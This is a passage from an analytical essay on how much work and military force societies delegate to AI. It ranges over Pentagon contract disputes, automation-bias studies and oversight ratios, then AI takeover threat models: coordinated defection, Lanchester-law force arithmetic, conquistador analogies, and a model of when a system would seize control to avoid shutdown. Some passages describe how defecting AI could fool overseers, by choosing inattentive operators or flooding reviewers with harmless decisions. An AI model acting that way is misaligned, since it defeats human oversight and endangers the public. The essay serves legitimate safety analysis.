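In 2026 Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by contract. It had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, as had Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon later asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said current AI was not reliable enough to run them.

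The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any leading AI model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about permission for future use. The directive allows fully autonomous weapons once senior officials have approved them, but Anthropic's contract condition would have ruled out using Claude in them altogether.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to phase out its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. A judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals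 court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that the department had enough grounds to see the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon made a serious argument that a private company could decide the outcome of a battle if it can withdraw a system that soldiers depend on. Trump's June memorandum therefore instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they rely on, or substantially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links this provision on ending contracts to the Anthropic dispute.

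This rule could hinder a joint defection by making it harder for a defecting model at an AI company to corrupt every military copy through an update. But it could also help one, because a company that discovered a hidden goal in its model could not switch off the military copies itself. The company would have to convince the Pentagon to do so, and the Pentagon might have only the model's good record to judge by.

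A contract also does little to limit how much work an army delegates to AI systems when several companies sell similar products. If one company refuses a use, the army can buy from another and delegate as much as before.

### The UN talks

A treaty could bind rival armies as well as rival companies. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security reports that governments had still not agreed on one in the summer of 2026, partly because they disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The talks proceed by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement that most others want.

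The draft that negotiators discussed in 2025 included limits on a weapon's targets, where and how long it could operate, and the scale of its use. These could limit how much an army delegates to a weapon in a single attack, but the army could still launch any number of attacks. Outsiders would also struggle to verify compliance, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can differ only in their software.

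### Nuclear weapons

The closest thing to a complete ban on delegation to AI covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use them. In December 2024, Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring deliberate human action to carry out such a decision. A month earlier, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

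The Senate committee's draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

Even a perfect ban would leave the president dependent on information that AI might supply. In November 1979, a training scenario got into an American warning system's computers and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. If AI systems ran both the warning computers and the sensors, and defected together, that check would also show an attack. The president would still decide, but on false evidence and with only minutes to consider it.

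### Reactors, grids and airliners

Older safety rules require people to be present. An American nuclear plant with one working reactor must normally have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on site during each shift, with one of the four at the controls at all times. The rule lets software run the reactor while the operators watch, but it makes automation less profitable because the company cannot dismiss them. It also keeps people available who know how to take over.

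Regulators have begun to relax these numbers for new designs. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a plan by the company NuScale for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. That is a quarter of an operator per reactor instead of four. The commission accepted the plan mainly because the reactors can cool themselves without human action, so the decision was not a judgement about AI. In 2024 it proposed letting developers of advanced reactors justify their own staffing levels instead of following a fixed table.

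North American grid rules require certified operators in real-time control positions but do not specify how much of the work those operators must do themselves. A more useful rule for recovery requires the organisations that run the grid to have backup control that does not depend on the main control centre and can take over within two hours. But if both centres ran the same AI model, they could fail together in a defection even if they were far apart.

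American airliners must have at least two pilots, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. Pilots must also make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, some of which they can do in a simulator. Practice requirements like this address the loss of skill that makes delegation hard to reverse, but most jobs that AI is taking over have no equivalent.

Aircraft makers have sought permission for one pilot to rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. In 2025 a study for the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that, with current cockpits, this could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The agency had to consider that a lone pilot might fall ill, get tired or miss a mistake that a colleague would have caught. The makers had to prove that using fewer pilots was safe, whereas Article 14 requires no separate justification for a low number of overseers.

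### California's ban on Waymo's freeway rides

Authorities can also reduce delegation that has already happened. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and nothing hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to offer rides on city streets.

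The order stopped these rides on California's freeways. It worked because a single company controlled the fleet, the cars obeyed the company, and passengers could use other cars or avoid the freeway. If driverless cars had made up 60% of the state's freeway traffic and many residents no longer knew how to drive, the same order would have stranded people and goods, and officials would have hesitated to issue it.

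Cutting back delegation can do harm even when it is easy. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that holds on freeways, passengers who switched to human drivers were in more danger after the ban. Regulators will face this trade-off whenever a system is safer than people on average but could fail, or defect, on a large scale.

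### How well people check machines

Most of these rules rely on someone noticing when a machine is wrong. Psychologists have studied this for decades, and the results are discouraging.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer that alerted them to events and was usually right. When the computer missed an event, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When the computer gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The participants were not pilots, but they also had much less to do than a real crew.

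Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
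| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. No patient's health was at stake in the experiment, so the same doctors might take more care at work, or they might take less because they read far more than 50 images in a working day.

People also approve decisions too quickly to have checked them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had picked out the claims, and many states require a doctor to review such rejections. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes about 100 hours at that speed, but 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process helped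 to pay doctors faster for routine procedures. If the average is right, the doctors hardly examined the claims, and spent far less time on each than the 20 seconds that officers in Gaza reportedly spent on each suggested target.

Better design can reduce the problem. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, or wait for it. They followed bad suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that lets its staff choose their software may end up with the least protective kind.

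Training and accountability can help too. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that people who had experienced the machine's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not completely. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer mistakes when they expected to have to justify their accuracy. But Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

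All of these experiments involved machines that made mistakes, and a defecting system could be much harder to catch. It could give correct advice for years, learn which operators check least, and defect when they are tired or busy.

### One operator and 500 systems

The number of systems each person supervises can matter more than any of these remedies. Suppose an operator supervises five AI systems that each make 12 decisions an hour, and she needs 30 seconds to examine a decision properly. She can examine all 60 decisions each hour before they take effect. If her employer then gives her 500 systems, with the same screen, training and stop button, they will make 6,000 decisions an hour, and she can properly examine at most 120 of them.

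| Systems | Decisions an hour | Time available for each | Share she can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 60 seconds | 100% |
| 10 | 120 | 30 seconds | 100% |
| 50 | 600 | 6 seconds | 20% |
| 500 | 6,000 | 0.6 seconds | 2% |

In every row, a person can monitor, override and halt the systems. A court might decide that 0.6 seconds is too short for the effective oversight that Article 14 requires, but the article does not limit the number of systems, so the employer could argue that the arrangement complies.

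The defecting share depends heavily on how many decisions the operator can examine. If AI makes 60% of all decisions and half of its systems would defect, the share is zero when she examines every decision and catches every harmful one. When she can examine only 2%, the share rises to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.98, or about 29%, even though AI still makes 60% of the decisions.

The systems make 100 decisions a minute, and the person in charge can examine two of them. Checking such a small random sample is still useful against slow misconduct. If 1% of decisions are harmful, she has about a 70% chance of examining at least one harmful decision within an hour. Sampling does little against a sudden defection, because by the time she presses the stop button, the other 98 decisions made that minute may have taken effect, and stopping the systems does not undo them.

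A law could cap delegation by limiting how many AI systems one operator may supervise. If the limit were 10, a company that wanted to run 500 would need 50 operators on duty, just as a nuclear reactor needs a licensed crew. Paying them would cancel much of the saving that makes AI attractive, so companies would probably ask to use another AI to choose which decisions the operators see. If that AI joined the defection, it could fill the operators' time with harmless decisions.

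## Share of work compared with share of force

A parliament that wanted to cap delegation could limit how much of the country's work AI does, or how many of the country's weapons, machines and switches AI commands. The cases suggest that these limits would protect against different dangers. Algorithms place most orders on the US stock market, yet people could still pause trading and cancel trades during the flash crash. CAPSAT, a unit that made up only about a twentieth of Madagascar's army, helped to bring down two presidents.

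### The argument for force

The case for watching force has three premises:

1. If defecting systems ignore orders, people can regain control only by physical means, such as cutting the power to a data centre.
2. Defectors that can go on preventing this have won.
3. Preventing it takes coercive capacity, which office work does not provide.

If all three hold, AI could do nearly all of a country's office work without reaching the decisive threshold, but might reach it by running a small share of the armed forces.

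The first premise is hard to dispute. The second depends on how long the defectors can hold a data centre, since holding one for only a week would not be enough to win. The third is the weakest, because a government that relies on AI might have loyal soldiers outside a data centre and still not order them in, for fear of the consequences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and argues that a country that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger its own security.

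In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on the subject, says that human plotters could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of the AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This suggests that a small share of force could be enough, and the reasoning also applies to AI systems acting for themselves.

Suppose an army has 1,000 robots and 100 of them defect. If the other 900 shut down whenever they are unsure who is in charge, the defectors face no robots at all. If 200 of the 900 keep obeying lawful orders, those 200 outnumber the defectors two to one. Shutting down when in doubt is sensible for a single robot, but as a rule for the whole army it could reduce the number of defectors needed to succeed. CAPSAT succeeded because most other units stood aside, and a shutdown rule would give defecting robots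 the same advantage without their having to persuade anyone.

### The argument for work

Armed forces wear out. If 2% of a robot army broke down each day and nobody repaired it, half would be out of action within five weeks. Repairs require spare parts, factories, electricity and money, and commanders need information about where to send the robots. The people who provide these things can refuse to do so.

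Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society had stopped cooperating. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that a coup in a country that had automated only its army would still bring the country to a halt. He says the coup might succeed anyway, because robots would fire on protesters when human soldiers might refuse, and because the new rulers could replace strikers if AI could also run the wider economy. Drones could also follow individual workers to make sure they did their jobs.

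If Davidson is right, defectors need a smaller share of force as AI takes over more of the work. A threshold stated only as a percentage of the armed forces would then be incomplete.

*War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) argues that robotic armies shift power from citizens to companies. Robots don't dodge the draft, desert or mutiny as soldiers can, but governments that use them depend on the firms that build, maintain and connect them. During the recent war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription tier for controlling uncrewed munitions, and the cost of each drone doubled. Severini doubts that nationalising such firms would help, because it would destroy the incentives that make them innovative, and skilled staff might leave. He is writing about companies that people run, but if AI did most of these companies' engineering, it could gain some of the same bargaining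 power without controlling any weapons.

### *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the strongest case that the share of work matters. They argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system defected and every system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to function, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it. AI could eventually replace people in almost all tasks, whereas earlier machines replaced them only in particular ones.

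Workers have received about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals.

People could lose this influence without becoming poorer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Workers' total pay stays the same, but it now buys a share of output one-tenth as large. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

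Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens' taxes less and can use that income to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer depend on people who could refuse to put down a protest. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complex that people could not use them without its help.

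*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armies. It suggests that countries might do best to insist that their enemies keep people in control of weapons, because fully autonomous forces would lack human compassion.

An ideology that killed all its followers used to die with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such an ideology alive. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of culture spreading through machines in Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users wrote about it online, their posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out the same personality in other companies' models, though the actual harm was small.

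A remedy in one of these areas can worsen problems in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People could then afford food, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend limiting AI's autonomy and ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them could fall behind. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

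### Objections and replies

AI systems could gain power without people losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats the two as separate developments and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the economic link is weak. People would lose their wages, but the income would by default go to the human owners of the companies and computers. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to concentrate among a few people. He also doubts that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would compete until they had all lost control, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from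 misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that formal ownership may bring little control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has hardly any say over the money. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. The heads of governments and large companies often serve their institutions more than they control them, so AI systems loyal to an institution might leave its leaders to approve whatever the systems proposed. Another reply was that people who lose their savings can live on wages if they can still find work, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

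One commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually. Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown after they defied Parliament, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers knowing what might happen if they refused. On this reading, the monarchy's decline supports the argument for force.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it, sometimes before the technology arrives. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise argues that the remedies are political, because people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

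These objections are convincing as long as people still staff the government. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. A vote to cut back AI would also need someone to carry it out.

The comparison with rentier states supports only part of the argument. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman give their citizens generous services but little political power, which resembles relative disempowerment more than absolute. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, wrongly says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its people heavily. People rule all of these countries, so Kulveit and colleagues make a strong case that most people could lose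 influence, and a weaker one that everybody would. People might also later find a way to restore their influence.

### Control points

Both shares can mislead if a few systems control many others. Suppose an army's 10,000 robots take orders from five servers, each commanding 2,000 robots, and AI runs three of the servers. AI then runs only 3 of the 10,005 machines, or 0.03%, but the robots that would obey it make up 60% of the force.

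Ukraine has already faced this problem with a human in charge of the control point. Severini notes that Elon Musk denied it access to the Starlink satellite network in waters off Crimea, which limited how Ukraine could use its own weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of the army as well as disable it for its owner. AI's share of force could then jump from 5% to 50% overnight, without any government delegating more force to AI.

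*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* speculates that control over automated infrastructure may come to matter more than taxes from a broad workforce. It predicts that governments will find mass protests easier to ignore, while individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems. Control points could therefore help people as well as AI systems, since a few engineers might stop a defection that millions of protesters could not.

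Control points are easier to recognise after a crisis than before one. Coup plotters have long seized broadcasting stations, but President Erdoğan got around the Turkish plotters in 2016 with a video call. A system is a control point only if people cannot work around it before the damage becomes too great, so its importance depends on what backups they have.

### Two societies

In an imaginary Country A, AI does 70% of the work, measured in hours, and commands 5% of the armed forces, measured in units of equal strength. In an imaginary Country B, it does 20% of the work and commands 50% of the forces. In both countries, all the AI systems defect on the same day, and none needs human confirmation to act.

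Country A's government still has 95% of its forces, so its soldiers could probably shut down the data centres within days. The country would then lose the 70% of its work that AI was doing. Suppose a quarter of all work is essential, such as supplying food, water, electricity and medicine, and AI was doing 70% of that too. People would have to take over that essential work, which is 17.5% of all work. Plenty of people would be available, because AI had replaced so many workers, but they might not know how to do it. If supplies lasted three months and training took six, shutting down the AI systems could kill more people than leaving them on. The government might decide to bargain with the defectors instead.

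In Country B, losing a fifth of the work would cause a severe recession, but most people would still know how to do their jobs. The immediate danger is that half of the armed forces would have turned on the other half. The government could lose the capital within days, especially if some human units stood aside. But the defectors would depend on people for most of the work that keeps them running. If workers refused to repair the robots, half would be out of action in five weeks at the breakdown rate assumed earlier. The defectors would have to coerce enough technicians into making repairs before then.

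| What people could still do | Country A: 70% of work, 5% of force | Country B: 20% of work, 50% of force |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the AI systems by force | Probably, within days | Only by winning a war |
| Live without AI's work | Only if they learn essential jobs before supplies run out | Yes, with a severe recession |
| Weaken the defectors by striking | Only a little, unless people still do some indispensable job | Yes, if they can withstand coercion |

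Country B looks closer to the decisive threshold for a sudden defection. People in Country A would still have a way to stop the systems, although using it might kill a great many people. If there were no defection, Country A would be further along the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because its economy needs far fewer workers, but its mostly human army could still refuse to act against the public.

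Control points could reverse the comparison. If Country A's 5% included the network that carries every military order, its other forces might be unable to act together. If all of Country B's robots needed fuel from depots that people ran by hand, its defectors might last only days.

### Which figures to watch

The three views call for different measurements.

| What decides the outcome | Figure to watch | A known value |
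|---|---|---|
| Force | Share of drones that attack targets no person chose | Very roughly 0.04 to 0.4% in the war in Ukraine, late 2026 |
| Force | People needed for each attack | Three to six for a typical FPV drone strike |
| Work | Labour's share of GDP | About 60% in the United States |
| Control points | Time needed to restore a service by hand | About six hours after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity companies |

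Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For governments, they suggest measuring AI's role in the security forces, and also the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law.

Wages may be a poor early warning. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation, then collapse before AI can do everything. A government that waited for wages to fall might have little time to respond.

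Control points are the hardest to measure from statistics, but a country could look for them with drills. It could disconnect the AI systems in one region for a day, record which services stopped, and time how long staff took to restore them. The drill would probably underestimate the danger from a defection, because the systems would not be trying to keep the staff out.

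## How capability changes the share required

Most writers on AI takeover accept that more capable systems could succeed with fewer permissions and a smaller share of the work. They disagree about how far intelligence can make up for a lack of robots, weapons and control over infrastructure. A drill that disconnects a region's AI systems for a day tests only the models installed then, and a year later the same data centres could be running far more capable models with the same permissions and share of the work.

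### How far intelligence can replace physical means

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a single system far more intelligent than people. The system could persuade its keepers to give it an internet connection, or hack its way out, then prepare in secret and invent weapons that nobody could defend against. Its defection could be irreversible even if people had delegated almost no work to it, because it would acquire its physical means after escaping.

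Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue much the same in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* suggests that AI could use human infrastructure until it developed something better. It could seize industrial machines and use existing robots to make new ones. On this view, the machines only have to exist and be open to attack, even if AI has not been put in charge of them.

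The argument depends on how quickly a very intelligent system could invent things. A mind that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would do about 190 years of thinking in a week, but its experiments would take as long as anyone else's. Supporters reply that it would replace most experiments with planning and simulation, and would work with microbes or tiny machines that it could test quickly. According to a review in Lawfare, the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

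In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo predicts that superintelligent AI will at first struggle to affect the physical world directly, but will then pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months.

Writers who consider AI of roughly human ability set a much higher threshold. Karnofsky's scenario requires an enormous number of AI systems, and in Christiano's, AI systems already run most of the economy. In RAND's study of extinction, AI would also need control of key physical systems.

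| Writer | Ability of each system | Embedding needed | Assumption about physical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Far above human | Almost none | New technology and manipulated people can supply them |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Far above human | Almost none | AI can seize what people have built |
| Kokotajlo | Far above human | Some, or a few months to build robots | Intelligence can build them quickly |
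| Karnofsky | About human | Little at first, but hundreds of millions of copies | Copies can earn money and recruit human allies |
| Christiano | Human or somewhat above | Most of the economy and armed forces | People have already handed them over |

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a way to narrow the disagreement. Researchers would pick a specific technology and describe the AI precisely, for instance as one that runs on a single H100 chip and can replace any remote worker. They would then estimate how long that AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would use. Without such estimates for the technologies a takeover would require, the positions in the table rest largely on intuition.

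### Lanchester's laws

Two formulas that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War give a simple version of the trade-off. They describe how numbers and effectiveness combine when two forces wear each other down. A unit's effectiveness is the rate at which it destroys enemy units.

The linear law describes soldiers with spears, who can each fight only one opponent at a time. If defectors make up 10% of all forces, each of them has nine opponents to defeat in turn, so each has to be nine times as effective as an opponent.

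The square law describes aimed fire from a distance, where a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Suppose 100 robots defect from an army of 1,000. The 900 loyal robots fire nine times as many shots as the defectors, at one-ninth as many targets. To break even, each defector has to be 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective as a loyal robot.

If *s* is the defectors' share of all forces, the effectiveness they need is:

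linear law: (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

square law: ((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*)²

| Defectors' share of forces | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 81 times |
| 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

Modern battles mix both kinds of fighting, so some analysts raise the ratio of forces to the power of 1.5. Defectors with 10% of the forces would then have to be 27 times as effective, unit for unit, as their opponents. Under the square law, better units are a poor substitute for more units. If the defectors' share fell from 10% to 5%, their remaining units would have to become more than four times as effective to compensate.

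The laws leave out most of what would decide an AI takeover. They assume that every unit on both sides fights, that losses build up gradually, and that nobody changes sides. A surprise attack that destroys the other side's command centre in a minute breaks those assumptions. The military analyst Robert Helmbold compared battles spanning centuries and found that the ratio of forces does not reliably predict the outcome even of ordinary battles.

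Effectiveness is also a poor measure of intelligence. A brilliant commander cannot make a rifle fire 81 times as fast, but might change how many rifles each side has. If the defectors with 10% took over another 15% of the forces with a cyberattack, the effectiveness they needed would fall from 81 to 9. If they instead persuaded half of the loyal forces to stay out of the fight, it would fall to about 20. Lanchester's laws treat these shares as fixed before the battle begins, but a highly capable AI would probably concentrate on changing them.

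### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo argued in an essay, and again in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that a conqueror does not have to start with more power than everyone else combined. He cited three small European forces of the early 1500s as counterexamples.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and brought down the Aztec empire within two and a half years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade, including Goa and Malacca. None of them had the full strength of Spain or Portugal behind him.

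Kokotajlo does not think that steel, horses and guns alone explain how Cortés conquered Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have done the same if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the rest to strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had practised in earlier conquests, while their opponents had never met such an enemy. He concludes that AI might take over with a modest advantage in technology and cunning.

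One objection is that disease had weakened the empires the conquistadors defeated. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons were fighting a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso in Asia, and that it cannot have cut an empire's strength by more than about 90%. A small force that could take a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease could therefore still take one 1,000 times its size without it. His critics reply that strength does not fall in proportion to population, because a state that loses most of its people and commanders can no longer organise its defence. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos" to the essay, then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

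Historians also stress local allies. The Tlaxcalans and other peoples had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and by Kokotajlo's own figure they made up about 98% of Cortés's army. From their side, the war was largely a revolt in which a few hundred foreigners took part. This is hard to judge from the surviving accounts because, as Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, the Spaniards wrote many of them to present the conquest as a just war.

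Kokotajlo treats the alliances as support for his argument, because cunning helps to win allies. The East India Company also won an ally in Bengal before the Battle of Plassey in 1757. Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers against roughly 50,000, but the opposing commander had secretly agreed to change sides and kept much of the army out of the battle. Clive's men were about 6% of those on the field, close to CAPSAT's share of Madagascar's army.

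Cortés's reliance on local allies weakens the case for a takeover by AI systems without human support. He was one more contender in a region where cities had long made and broken alliances. The Tlaxcalans could not have known that helping him would lead to three centuries of Spanish rule, but people today have read many warnings about AI. An AI that wanted allies would therefore do better to hide behind a human faction, as Kokotajlo suggests when he imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them.

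The odds may also be lower than the three successes imply. Some attempts failed, though Kokotajlo knows of few and so rejects the charge of cherry-picking. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four members of his expedition eventually reached Mexico City. The conquests also took longer to become irreversible than the famous battles suggest. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured the emperor.

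### The supply chain objection

Unlike the conquistadors, who could live off the land, AI systems need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and a war could cut off all three. The newsletter Understanding AI has pointed out that few if any robots are agile enough to repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers. If the workers who maintain a national grid fled or died, much of it could fail within days, and the data centres would stop once their backup fuel ran out. One reader of the newsletter suggested that governments consider banning robots that can do such work, so that computers would still depend on people.

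Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI has no reason to destroy what it depends on. It could keep people working, openly or through deception, until it had its own machines. Stalin needed years to build the alliances that gave him control of the Soviet state, and he did not have to rebuild its industry because he took it over intact.

Another reply is that a small AI population could survive the collapse. If everyone died and one human-level AI were left with a single chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, it could scavenge parts, run more copies of itself and build more robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and the world's data centres hold millions of spare chips. Eventually the AI might make chips by a slow method simpler than today's, because it would not have to compete on price.

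This reply is plausible as an account of how an AI could survive without people, but it barely addresses how the AI would win. The scenario starts after everyone has died, and an AI with two robots could not defeat people who were still alive. The supply chain objection is therefore strongest against a sudden, violent defection, which would need either a great deal of automated industry or very advanced technology. It is weaker against a takeover that keeps the power stations running and the workers in their jobs.

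### When a defection would be tried

AI systems might attempt a defection at a smaller or larger share than the one needed for it to succeed. A system might try too early because it expects to be shut down anyway, or wait long after it could have won.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a system that chooses between cooperating with people and seizing control. The system gains one point for each period it keeps running, and it values each period's point at 99% of the one before. If it cooperates, people have a fixed chance of shutting it down in every period. If it seizes control, it loses some points once and then runs forever.

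With a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth about 50 points to a system, and control is worth 99 points minus whatever the system loses by seizing it. The system therefore does better by seizing control unless it would lose more than about 49 points by doing so. A system that cares enough about not harming or disobeying people would count that loss as far more than 49 points, and would never try.

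Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt instead ends in permanent shutdown, and attempting has no other downside, the system should try only when its chance of success, multiplied by 99, is greater than the value of cooperating.

| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 points | 92% |
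| 1% | 50 points | 51% |
| 10% | 9 points | 9% |

If defectors would win one time in ten with 5% of a country's forces and nine times in ten with 40%, a system facing a 10% risk of shutdown would try once it held around 5%. A system facing a 0.1% risk would wait until it held more than 40%. Frequent shutdowns could therefore provoke early attempts, most of which would fail and warn everybody. Operators who rarely shut systems down might see no attempts while the systems' share grew far beyond the decisive threshold.

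The philosopher Simon Goldstein describes the same balance in The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*. He expects conflict to become rational for AI systems once they control enough resources that their chance of success outweighs people's ability to design systems that can be shut down.

### Why the two sides might not make a deal

Even systems with a good chance of winning might prefer an agreement, because war destroys part of what both sides want. Goldstein explores this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), using the bargaining model of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995.

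Suppose AI systems have a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the prize. On average, fighting would bring them 0.6 × 0.8, or 48% of the original prize, and would bring people 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Both sides should therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI systems between 48% and 68%. In Fearon's version, war harms each side whether it wins or loses, and harm equal to 20% of the prize would lower the minimum the AI systems should accept to 40%.

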